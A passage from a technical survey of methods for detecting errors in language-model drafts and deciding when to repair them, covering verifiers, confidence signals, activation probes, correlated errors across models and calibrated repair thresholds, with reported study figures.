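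*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested an even simpler flag, a message that the previous answer was incorrect with a request to answer again. The gains were small and inconsistent, and some arose because the message narrowed the choices. On a yes-or-no question, for example, learning that one answer is incorrect reveals the other as correct. A false alarm on such a question would push the model away from a correct answer just as strongly.

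Extra samples can be more useful for choosing an answer than for triggering a retry. When Polat and colleagues ranked eight samples and kept the best, the error rate for formation energies was 21%, slightly below the 24% from database-gated repair. The models had evidently been trained on many of these values but recalled them unreliably. The method needed eight generations per question, versus about 1.75 for the gated pipeline, and it did worse on molecular formulas that the models had never learned.

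### Disagreement between an actor and a verifier

A verifier can supply information without a database if it works out part of the answer itself. *EliSeg* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system that outlines abnormalities on chest X-rays, guided by the radiologist's written report. The report also mentions findings that are absent, uncertain or long resolved, which the system should not outline.

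One model, the Actor, reads the image and a sentence from the report. It chooses an action (outline something, reject the finding or do nothing), decides how many targets there are, and draws them. A separate model, the Verifier, reads only the text, not the image or the Actor's output. For each of seven findings, it records whether the sentence describes it as present, negated, past, uncertain or absent. If the two models agree on the action and the number of targets, the system keeps the Actor's drawing. Otherwise the Actor draws again, using the action and number that follow from the Verifier's list.

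The gate fired on 22% of 270 sentences that each contained something to outline. Peng and colleagues measured the effect with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the reference outline to 1 for a perfect match.

| What the Actor had done | Share of sentences | Average change in Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to outline anything | 10% | +0.551 |
| Missed at least one target | 12% | +0.216 |
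| Outlined every target | 78% | −0.001 |

About two thirds of the total improvement came from the sentences where the Actor had drawn nothing. The near-zero change in the last row shows that the gate rarely disturbed drawings that were already complete. This is a modest result, because a draft can't change when the gate doesn't trigger a repair.

The sample also left out sentences where any outline would be a mistake. In a separate test, the system should have rejected all 600 mentions of findings, but it outlined 14.2% of them, including 29% of those that referred to past conditions.

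The gate compares only actions and totals. If the Actor outlines one finding while the Verifier lists a different one, the totals match and the gate misses the error. The Verifier also makes mistakes. In a check of 330 sentences, its list exactly matched the reference for 74.2% of them. It listed too many targets for 5.6%, which makes the system draw an outline that shouldn't exist.

The Verifier is also slow. It takes about 2.9 seconds per sentence, five times as long as the redrawing it triggers, and it runs on every sentence. Processing eight sentences together roughly halves that time.

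A verifier that only judges an answer gives the repair step less information than one that also supplies a replacement. Polat and colleagues had a strong reasoning model judge the chemistry drafts without tools. On molecular formulas, 86% of its flags were correct, the best result of any detector they tried. But it caught only 53% of wrong formation energies and supplied no replacement values. A judge may also share the draft model's mistakes, even if it does well on average.

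### Token-level and stated confidence

A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, so a pipeline with access to those probabilities gets a confidence signal with almost no extra computation. In *Reflective Confidence*, Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025) average this signal over a sliding window of recent tokens. They run some complete attempts at the problem, note the lowest confidence in each, and set a threshold at the 10th percentile of those lows. If confidence in a later attempt drops below the threshold, the system stops the attempt, asks the model to review its reasoning so far, and lets it continue from the correction.

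With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the method reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 73.3% when the system discarded low-confidence attempts and 70.0% with ordinary majority voting. The review prompt rescued 65.8% of the interrupted attempts, while restarting from the last sentence rescued 35.4%. The lead over discarding is only three problems, but the result fits the distinction between recall and reasoning, since a model can find a mistake in a derivation by working through it again but can't derive a formation energy it only partly recalls.

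Low confidence in a token doesn't mean the token is wrong. In *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025), the tokens that most often crossed an uncertainty threshold were words such as "so", "but", "maybe" and "the". The reasoning could go several ways at these words, so they are reasonable places to intervene but poor evidence of an error. Some gates also have a firing rate fixed in advance. *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) sets its threshold so that about 5% of tokens get extra computation, and a rule like that selects the most uncertain tokens even in a flawless answer.

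Confidence in a whole answer is equally uneven. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how well average token probability separated right from wrong answers for LLaMA2-13B. The AUROC was 0.949 on a set of science questions but 0.480, about chance, on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. The answers came from prepared pairs, not the model's own drafts, so neither figure transfers directly to a pipeline. But because performance can vary this much by subject, a confidence trigger needs testing on the kind of questions the pipeline will handle. Zhang's learned gate combines confidence measures with other features of the draft.

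The simplest option is to ask the model how confident it is, which takes one short query. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. In one problem, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the model has to work out how much he collects in a week. Qwen2.5-3B multiplied the daily total of 260 litres by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence at 5.

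Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* that the stated confidence of small models collapsed to two extreme values, with similar error rates at both. A repair gate based on such a score can do little to separate wrong answers from right ones at any threshold.

### Signals from inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing, can reveal errors that its text and stated confidence don't. Researchers look for these errors by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict whether the answer is wrong. This requires access to the activations, which commercial services rarely give, and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

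Yuan and colleagues trained probes on 100 maths problems. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.674 for stated confidence, 0.676 for average token probability and 0.823 for agreement among five samples, which takes far more compute. For the cow problem, it estimated a 93% chance of error. Probes for four other models scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Probes trained on maths were close to useless on common-sense questions, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55.

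Good detection did not lead to good repairs. Retrying lowered accuracy from 60% to 57% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 70% to 67% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's text describes the probe as triggering these retries, but its results table labels them "Always retry", so the probe may not have chosen them. Even with a perfect trigger, which used the correct answers to retry only the wrong drafts, accuracy rose by just one point for each model.

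A perfect gate gains (1 − a)r, so these figures imply that a retry fixed about one in 40 of the smaller model's wrong drafts and one in 30 of the larger model's. Repairs rarely worked here because the retries brought in no outside information, whereas in the chemistry study the repairs worked and the limit was detecting errors.

The probe was worse than a majority vote at choosing between answers. When the smaller model made 12 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was correct for 88% of problems. Picking the attempt with the lowest error score from the probe gave 62% accuracy, while a majority vote gave 75%.

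One reason may be that the probe partly measures how hard a problem is. On problems where the 3-billion-parameter model had both right and wrong attempts, the average error score was 0.28 for right attempts and 0.48 for wrong ones. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were hardly different, at 0.45 and 0.50. A trigger that mainly picks out hard problems has the same weakness as one based on scattered samples.

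A probe can also detect a real error that doesn't determine the answer. Goel and colleagues planted a wrong value in an earlier step of an arithmetic problem and trained probes to detect it. The probes detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98, but they did no better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

When the probe triggered a repair, regenerating the suspect step broke nearly as many correct answers as it fixed. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one the probe scored as least likely to be an error was safer. It fixed four answers and broke none on Llama-3.1-8B, but each run took about ten times as much compute.

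Probe-triggered repair has worked better for counting objects in pictures. El-Shangiti and colleagues had the model recount only when an error detector flagged its first count, and accuracy rose by up to 15.6 points. The model still has access to the picture when it recounts, so it can use evidence that it misused the first time. The probes were also trained on the same kind of image, containing one to nine objects. For text reasoning, the gain can be tiny. When Chen, Hu and Hong had LLaMA2-7B revise only the reasoning steps that a probe scored below 50% confidence, average accuracy over five datasets rose from 53.3% to 53.7%.

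### Comparing the triggers

The table gives Polat and colleagues' results on saved drafts, with molecular formulas first and formation energies second. Their false-alarm figures are the share of flags that fell on correct values, which differs from the false-alarm rate u. AUROC reflects both detection and false alarms. Since the tasks and models differ, the figures are most useful for comparing triggers within the same study.

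| Trigger | Cost of checking | Detection | False alarms | What the repair step receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database check (Polat and colleagues) | No model call | 92%; 31% | 49%; 45% of flags | The reference value |
| Disagreement among eight samples (Polat and colleagues) | Eight generations | 85%; 67% | 60%; 64% of flags | Nothing new |
| Semantic entropy (Polat and colleagues) | Eight generations | 93%; 57% | 69%; 49% of flags | Nothing new |
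| Model as judge (Polat and colleagues) | A call to a strong model | 71%; 53% | 14%; 47% of flags | A verdict |
| Actor and Verifier (Peng and colleagues) | 2.9 seconds per sentence | Fired on 22% of sentences | Too many targets on 5.6% of sentences | The action and number of targets |
| Agreement among five samples (Yuan and colleagues) | Five generations | AUROC 0.82 | In the AUROC | Nothing new |
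| Average token probability (Yuan and colleagues) | Almost none | AUROC 0.68 | In the AUROC | Nothing new |
| Stated confidence (Yuan and colleagues) | One short query | AUROC 0.67 | In the AUROC | Nothing new |
| Probe on activations (Yuan and colleagues) | One pass through the model, plus marked answers for training | AUROC 0.95 | In the AUROC | Nothing new |

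## Making sure the checks are independent

Each of these detection rates is specific to one pairing of check and draft model. A check that catches most errors in one model's drafts may miss most errors in another's if the check and the second model tend to fail on the same questions.

A check is independent of the draft if it is no more likely to be wrong when the draft is wrong than when the draft is right. Few checks fully meet this standard, so in practice it matters how often the check and the draft are wrong together. An error passes unnoticed only if both also give the same wrong answer. If the draft of the yogurt problem gives $37.50 and the check gives $60, both are wrong, but they disagree, so the gate still triggers a revision.

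### Two solvers and a thousand questions

Suppose a model drafts answers to 1,000 questions and a second solver, perhaps another model, answers them from scratch. Each is right 80% of the time, and the gate flags a draft whenever the two answers differ.

If the second solver's errors are unrelated to the draft's, it gets 20% of the questions wrong whether or not the draft is right. It therefore fails on 160 of the 800 questions with correct drafts and 40 of the 200 with wrong ones. If half of those 40 shared failures give the same wrong answer, the solver agrees with 20 wrong drafts.

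Now suppose the errors overlap. The second solver is still 80% accurate overall, but it fails on 60% of the problems where the draft is wrong, and in three quarters of those shared failures it gives the same wrong answer as the draft.

| Outcome (questions) | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only the draft right, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Only the second solver right, flagged | 160 | 80 |
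| Both wrong with different answers, flagged | 20 | 30 |
| Both wrong with the same answer, not flagged | 20 | 90 |
| Total flagged | 340 | 190 |

When the solvers' errors overlap, the number that go undetected rises from 20 to 90, although neither solver has become less accurate. Even a perfect repair step could then raise accuracy only to 91%, compared with 98% when the errors are unrelated. The solvers also agree on more answers, 810 instead of 660, but the share of those answers that are wrong rises from 3% to 11%.

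The break-even condition doesn't reveal this problem. The detection rate falls from 90% to 55%, but the false-alarm rate also falls, from 20% to 10%, because fewer of the second solver's errors occur where the draft is correct. The ratio t/u therefore improves from 4.5 to 5.5. But at the correction rate of 30% and damage rate of 10% used earlier, the net gain drops from 38 correct answers to 25.

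If the draft and the second solver are equally accurate, each is right on the same number of questions that the other gets wrong. Adopting the second solver's answer whenever they disagree would therefore not improve accuracy, so the pipeline needs further evidence to choose between the two answers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for shared failures. They apply it to models judging true-or-false claims, but the algebra holds for any two solvers. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

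share both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two checks each have a 20% error rate, they both fail on 4% + (16% × ρ) of answers, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Out of 1,000 answers, that means 40 shared failures when the checks' failures are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 120 when they overlap (ρ = 0.5).

Two solvers can't both be wrong on more questions than the more accurate one gets wrong. A second solver that was 95% accurate would make only 50 errors in 1,000 questions, so at most 50 wrong drafts could go undetected, even if all its errors coincided with the draft's. That is fewer than the 90 in the overlapping case. A highly accurate check can therefore be better than a mediocre one whose errors are more independent.

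### Samples, prompts, models and tools

The easiest second solver to add is another sample from the same model, but it is also the least independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared repeated samples from one model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 between samples and 0.42 between models. In the example above, the second solver would be wrong on 168 of the 200 wrong drafts at a correlation of 0.80, and on 107 at 0.42. Combining three different models also beat combining three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

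Rewording the prompt may not make checks much more independent, because the model still draws on the same knowledge and tendencies. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 members of a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each question from OpenAI models. The questions included GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. On half of the GPQA Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 repeatedly gave a wrong answer to at least one participant, and on 28% it did so for everyone who ran the question. Only two or three people ran each question on average, so a wider range of prompts might have exposed more of these errors.

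Giving the same model a different task can help more. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, inserted contradictions into US tax cases, such as a statement that a couple files both jointly and separately. The four models that were most accurate on the original cases usually ignored the conflict, returning the original case's answer 63% to 76% of the time. When asked whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

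Running the solver three times and treating any difference as a warning caught only 11% to 35%, far less than asking one question about the facts. Most of the models ran at temperature zero, which minimises random variation, so more varied samples might have caught more. Sadowski and Chudziak also acknowledge that a model checking its own input can miss the same contradiction both when checking and when solving.

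A program or a database adds something the model lacks, but only for the part of the work it does. If the model writes the program, the code may repeat the draft's misreading of the question. Databases also contain errors, such as the band gaps in the chemistry study that came from a different method, but the causes of those errors have little to do with the model.

Independence isn't enough, since a coin toss is independent of the draft but can't detect errors. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared ways to check database queries written by a model. Checking whether a query ran and returned any rows had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, because wrong queries often run without errors.

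### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a model from another developer reduces the overlap in errors, but usually not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincided more often when the models had the same developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. In Chen's test of 15 models on a mix of tasks, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

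When different models miss the same question, they often choose the same wrong answer. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time. Based on the options each model tended to choose, they would have matched 27% to 38% of the time by chance. These percentages are based on only 12 to 15 shared failures per pair, and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

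*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Adding more checks therefore brings diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made the panel about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems. Chen also proved that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often three or more fail together, so a team using several checks has to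 count joint failures directly.

Question format affects these counts. When Chen used GPQA as a multiple-choice test, every question got a correct answer from at least one model. Without the answer options, 10 of 79 questions got no correct answers. With only four options, a large group of models will usually include one that guesses correctly. A pipeline for open-ended questions may therefore have more joint failures than multiple-choice results suggest.

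Forecasting produced the highest correlations across model families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 predictions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so asking all three would add little to asking one. The correlations for human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

A lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer silent errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models from five families. They used probes on each model's activations to decide whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

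Individual pairs differed much more, with shares from 0.5% to 29%. Reading activations instead of text answers reduced the average share from 13.3% to 9.1%, entirely because the probes were more accurate. Measuring candidate pairs on questions with known answers is therefore a better way to choose a check than going by its developer.

Teams can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right. For text answers, it found 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted,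 depending on the dataset.

### A checker that chooses among existing answers

Explicit Strategy Verification (ESV) uses a second model to choose among answers that the first has already produced. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, designed it for maths problems, and it works in four steps:

1. The solver answers each problem four times. The most common answer serves as the draft.
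2. If all four answers agree, the system delivers that answer without further checks. This gate needs no extra model call.
3. If they differ, a checker examines one solution for each distinct answer in a single call, without knowing how many votes each answer received. It quotes the facts each solution relies on, notes whether the solution uses them correctly, tests whether the conditions for its method hold, and judges the solution sound or flawed.
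4. A fixed rule accepts an answer only if the checker judges it sound and finds no mismatched fact or violated condition. If several answers pass, the one with the most votes wins. If none pass, the draft stands.

The repair only selects from answers the solver has already given, without rewriting them. It can replace a correct draft with a wrong answer from another sample, and it can fix a wrong draft only if one of the four samples is right.

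Agrawal and colleagues tested three small solvers, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on 2,918 cases from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, a set of hard entrance-exam questions. Half the problems were altered versions of the originals, many designed so that the obvious method would give a wrong answer. The independent checker was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model with 117 billion parameters.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
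|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of four answers | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| ESV, solver checks its own answers | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| ESV, gpt-oss-120b checks | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b judges in free form | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Best possible choice among the four | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

With gpt-oss-120b as the checker, accuracy rose by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points, and the checks fixed 148 answers and broke 4 in total. When the solver checked its own answers with the same prompt and rule, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, although the JEEBench loss could be due to chance. The self-checks fixed 79 answers and broke 157.

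The solver's self-check often identified the crucial fact but still accepted an answer that contradicted it. In one altered problem, Sara earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four. The self-check quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from independence, because the checker, gpt-oss-120b, differs from the solvers in more than its family. It is also at least about ten times larger and has had reasoning training. Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure how well it answers the original problems by itself. If it would beat every way of choosing among the small models' answers, a team could use it to write the drafts.

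The checker had also helped select the altered problems, which could have favoured it. But ESV still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the original problems alone.

### When a verdict should overturn the vote

The votes already carry information, so overturning them takes strong evidence from a checker. Agrawal and colleagues measure that evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of correct answers the checker judges sound divided by the share of wrong answers it judges sound. This ratio serves a similar purpose to t/u for a gate, but it applies to a single answer competing with another.

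On a set of development questions from GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. Their odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are about 3.5 and 0.11. The first is about 32 times the second, so overturning a three-vote answer takes a likelihood ratio above about 32. If the vote splits 2–1–1, an answer with one vote needs a ratio of about 10 to displace the leader. In a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough.

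On GSM8K, the solvers judged 57.0% of correct answers and 36.5% of wrong ones as sound. That gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, enough to break a tie but not to overturn any majority. The independent checker approved 86.7% of correct answers and 1.8% of wrong ones, for a ratio of 47.5. Its ratio was 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench.

The thresholds are useful but approximate. When recalculated for each dataset, the threshold for overturning a 3–1 majority was slightly above the checker's ratio on GSM8K and well above it on MATH-500. ESV still overturned 19 such majorities across the two datasets, fixing 15 answers and breaking 2. One likely reason is that the checker usually judged the majority's solution flawed as well, evidence that the simple ratio leaves out.

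The structured form that gives ESV its name was a disadvantage. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned freely about the same candidates and chose one or none, it beat ESV by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points. This free-form judging fixed 264 answers, broke 6, and used fewer tokens than ESV. As the problems became harder, the share of correct answers that the structured check passed fell from 86.7% on GSM8K to 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on JEEBench. Relaxing the acceptance rule didn't help, because the checker's verdicts were too strict. A team building such a system should probably start with free-form judging.

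ESV's gate is much less independent than its checker. It relies entirely on disagreement among the solver's own samples, so an answer that all four samples share never reaches the checker. This was a minor problem on GSM8K, where 98% of the unanimous answers were right, but on JEEBench 46% of them were wrong. Sending unanimous answers to the checker could show when the system needs a new answer, though ESV couldn't fix the wrong ones because it would have no other candidate to select.

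There may also be little to gain when the solver is already strong. With solvers of 24 to 72 billion parameters, the most common of four sampled answers was right on 96.9% of the GSM8K problems, and always choosing the best of the four would have raised that only to 99.0%.

### Cheaper signals and weaker cross-checks

A second model can also check an answer without writing anything. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have it read the question and the draft in a single pass and record the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. Cross-model perplexity combines these probabilities into one score. A score of 1 means the second model assigned every token a probability of 1, and a score of 4 means it assigned each token, on average, a probability of one in four. A high score suggests an error. Because the method takes little compute,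 a pipeline could apply it to every draft, including the unanimous answers that ESV leaves unchecked.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the draft model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be larger. When Qwen-7B read answers from OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than chance.

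The results were weaker on other tasks. In the pairs that Gorbett and Jana highlight for GSM8K, the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.70, perhaps because one wrong step has little effect on the average for a long solution. On TriviaQA, the draft model's own perplexity was sometimes the better signal. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers worked better, but took 10 to 100 times as much computation. Perplexity also doesn't give the repair step any new facts, so it seems most useful for deciding which drafts to check with a method that takes more computation.

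Richardson's study of database queries gives clearer evidence that independent judges can complement each other. GPT-4o-mini wrote queries for 800 questions, and 45.1% of the queries returned the right result. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged these queries with AUROCs of 0.770 and 0.776, compared with 0.675 for agreement among GPT-4o-mini's own samples. Combining the two judges raised the AUROC to 0.822, but combining GPT-4o with sample agreement gave 0.754, slightly worse than GPT-4o alone.

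The correlation between the two judges' scores was only 0.43. Part of it must come from both judges being right about the same queries, since it was calculated from their scores and not just their errors. The judges also reported confidence in different ways, which may have lowered the correlation. The improvement from combining them is therefore better evidence of their independence than the correlation is.

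Comparing two models' answers doesn't necessarily produce more correct ones. In *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026), two models solved each problem separately and a third decided whether they had reached the same conclusion. The share of accepted answers was 48.7% before this cross-check and 47.4% after it. The paper recommends the method for deciding which answers to trust, not for improving accuracy. That recommendation is reasonable for a system that rejects disagreements without repairing them. But the similar rates don't show that the accepted answers were correct, since two models can agree on a mistake.

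The most pessimistic results come from *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026), which tested nine kinds of check on answers from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to 300 problems, ranging from competition maths to software repair. The checks included the model's own verdict, code execution, fixed rules and a separate model, GPT-4o-mini. Huang reports that they accepted between 76% and 98% of wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the problem and the answer, did no better than the others, accepting 84% of Llama's wrong answers and 90% of Qwen's. Huang concludes that correlated errors can't explain the failure.

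That conclusion goes too far, because GPT-4o-mini may have been too weak to judge these answers. The percentages also need caution, because Huang counts partly correct answers as wrong and doesn't define the rate consistently. One of the nine checks had access to the correct answers, yet its rate was 87%, which suggests that the figures partly depend on how the pipeline used its checks.

Huang got better results by having Python programs solve the competition maths and financial problems directly. Average accuracy across the six problem types rose from 18.7% to 28.0%, and no model had to judge whether an answer was right.

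## Setting the threshold at which repair starts

Whatever check a pipeline uses, its builder has to decide how likely an error must be before a repair starts. The answer depends on how often the repair step fixes wrong drafts and breaks correct ones, so finding it takes an experiment on labelled drafts:

1. Collect drafts on questions like those the pipeline will face, and label each one right or wrong.
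2. Repair every draft once, including the correct ones, with the repair step that the finished pipeline will use.
3. Compare the labels before and after repair to get the correction rate (r) and the damage rate (d).
4. Compute the break-even point, which is the chance of error at which a repair is as likely to break the draft as to fix it.
5. Fit a predictor that estimates each draft's chance of error from information available before the repair.
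6. Freeze the predictor and the threshold.
7. Test the gated pipeline on fresh questions.

Repairing correct drafts is the only way to measure the damage repair does to them. Logging each draft with its repair also lets a program work out, without calling the model again, what any threshold would have delivered, because a gate only chooses between the two.

### Calibrated Answer Repair

*When Self-Verification Hurts* applies this procedure in a system called Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR). The paper tests it with three open-weight models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on three sets of questions about company filings. FinRank requires a correct answer and a supporting passage, Fin-RATE includes comparisons between companies and over time, and FinQA requires calculations from text and tables.

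Financial answers are often partly right, so CAR's calibration uses answer requirements, the facts that a complete answer must state. A figure counts only if the answer ties it to the right company, period, unit and accounting concept. Suppose a question asks for two companies' 2023 profit margins, and the draft gives one correctly but gives the 2022 figure for the other. If the two margins are the only requirements, the draft's miss rate (m) is 50%.

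Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each requirement as met or unmet before and after repair. It agreed with human judgments on 91.8% of 400 test decisions. That is good agreement, but the measured damage rates were only 6.5% to 10%, so labelling errors could shift them noticeably.

The paper writes the correction rate as f, which is r here, and counts both rates over requirements instead of whole answers. The break-even point is the boundary given earlier, r/(r + d), restated as a miss rate instead of a chance of being correct:

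m* = d/(r + d)

On FinRank, the calibration drafts gave r = 0.142 and d = 0.095, so m* is 0.095/0.237, or 0.401. On FinQA, they gave r = 0.068 and d = 0.081, so m* is 0.081/0.149, or about 0.543.

| Measure | FinRank | Fin-RATE | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rate (r) | 0.142 | 0.115 | 0.068 |
| Damage rate (d) | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.081 |
| Break-even miss rate (m*) | 0.401 | 0.436 | 0.543 |
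| Drafts sent to repair | 62.7% | 55.4% | 44.1% |

A FinQA draft is worth repairing only if it is missing more than half its requirements. The threshold depended more on the kind of question than on the model. It varied little between models on the same benchmark, for example from 0.395 to 0.408 on FinRank.

### Predicting the miss rate

The finished pipeline can't see the list of requirements, so it has to estimate the miss rate. CAR first runs a probe on every draft. Unlike the probes on activations described earlier, this one is an ordinary call to the model, which reads the question, the evidence and the draft without editing anything. It answers yes or no to five questions about whether the draft seems to:

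- omit something the question asked for;
- attach a figure to the wrong company, period, unit or concept;
- make a claim the evidence doesn't support;
- contain a numerical error;
- misinterpret a comparison or trend.

A ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small to avoid overfitting, predicts the miss rate from the five verdicts and simple features such as the question's length and the number of companies and periods it names. The gate opens if the prediction is at least m*. The probe has already inspected the evidence by then, so a closed gate saves the work of the repair but not of the check.

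The predictions were only moderately accurate. Their correlation with the true miss rate was 0.512, so they explained about a quarter of its variation. The average error was 0.146, compared with 0.196 from always guessing the dataset's average. With a threshold of 0.401, errors of this size could easily lead to the wrong repair decision for a draft with a predicted miss rate of 0.30 or 0.50. The probe did help, since the text features alone reached a correlation of only 0.344.

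### What the gate contributed

Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, CAR recovered 14.6% of the requirements that drafts had missed and damaged 2.1% of those they had met. A generic verification pass, with a prompt to check the draft against the evidence and revise it if necessary, recovered 8.1% and damaged 6.7%. CAR also raised benchmark accuracy over the unrevised drafts by 2.7 to 5.9 percentage points in all nine combinations.

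These overall rates include drafts that CAR never tried to repair. Among those it tried to repair, recovery was 20.3% and damage 5.3%. The repair step left about a third of these drafts unchanged, and where the answer changed, the damage rate was 8.4%. The overall damage rate of 2.1% therefore understates the risk of an individual edit.

Dividing the overall rates by the rates among repaired drafts gives a rough idea of how well the gate worked. The drafts it sent to repair contained about 72% of the missed requirements but also about 40% of the requirements already met, so t/u is only 1.8 by this estimate.

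The paper also tests CAR with its components removed one at a time. The pointer identifies the passage or calculation for the repair step to inspect, and the edit limit restricts the repair to adding text or replacing a short part of the draft. The fixed checklist replaces checks chosen for each question.

| Accuracy (%) | FinRank, Qwen3-14B | FinQA, Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrevised drafts | 31.11 | 70.18 |
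| Full CAR | 35.56 | 72.97 |
| Fixed checklist | 31.85 | 72.10 |
| Every draft repaired | 30.37 | 70.53 |
| No pointer | 28.89 | 70.27 |
| Free rewriting | 27.41 | 68.96 |

Removing the gate lowered the FinRank score by 5.2 points, while removing the edit limit lowered it by 8.2. FinRank has only 135 test questions, so these losses are 7 and 11 questions. On FinQA, which has 1,147, the losses were 28 and 46 questions, which is stronger evidence that the edit limit matters more than the gate. The effects of the pointer and the gate were too close to rank on either benchmark.

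The gate still mattered, since repairing every draft left accuracy about where it started and adding the gate raised it on both benchmarks. But with free rewriting, accuracy fell below that of the unrevised drafts even with the gate. RARR, an earlier method that makes small edits where the evidence contradicts the draft, had no calibrated threshold but came close to CAR, recovering 13.8% of missed requirements and damaging 2.4% of met ones. A team with time for only one improvement should probably restrict the edits.

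CAR's calibration also has a problem, because the repair step must have worked better on the test questions than on the calibration drafts. Repairing every calibration draft gave an average correction rate of about 10.8% across the three benchmarks, compared with 14.6% in testing. The gate can't have caused the increase, since it can only block fixes. One possible reason is that the calibration trials assigned checks at random, while the finished system chose them.

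If the repair step did improve, the thresholds are probably too high for it. The rates among repaired drafts, 20.3% and 5.3%, would put the break-even point at 0.21. Repair might work less well on the drafts that the gate held back, so 0.21 could be too low, but the gap between it and the thresholds is large enough to justify measuring r and d again on the finished system.

### Using the formula or searching for a threshold

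The formula assumes that r and d are the same for every draft. The alternative is to try many thresholds on the logged drafts and keep the one that would have delivered the largest number of correct answers. This search allows r and d to vary, but the threshold it finds may have done well only by luck.

Chen and colleagues guarded against this by splitting each set of questions in half. They chose the confidence signal in advance, searched for a threshold on one half, and kept the labels for the other half encrypted until they had frozen their choice. In the one case that had looked marginally worthwhile, a 9-billion-parameter model answering trivia questions, the frozen threshold beat both always revising and never revising, but its lead over the better of the two was only half a percentage point, or one question out of 200. It was not clearly better than revising at random equally often.

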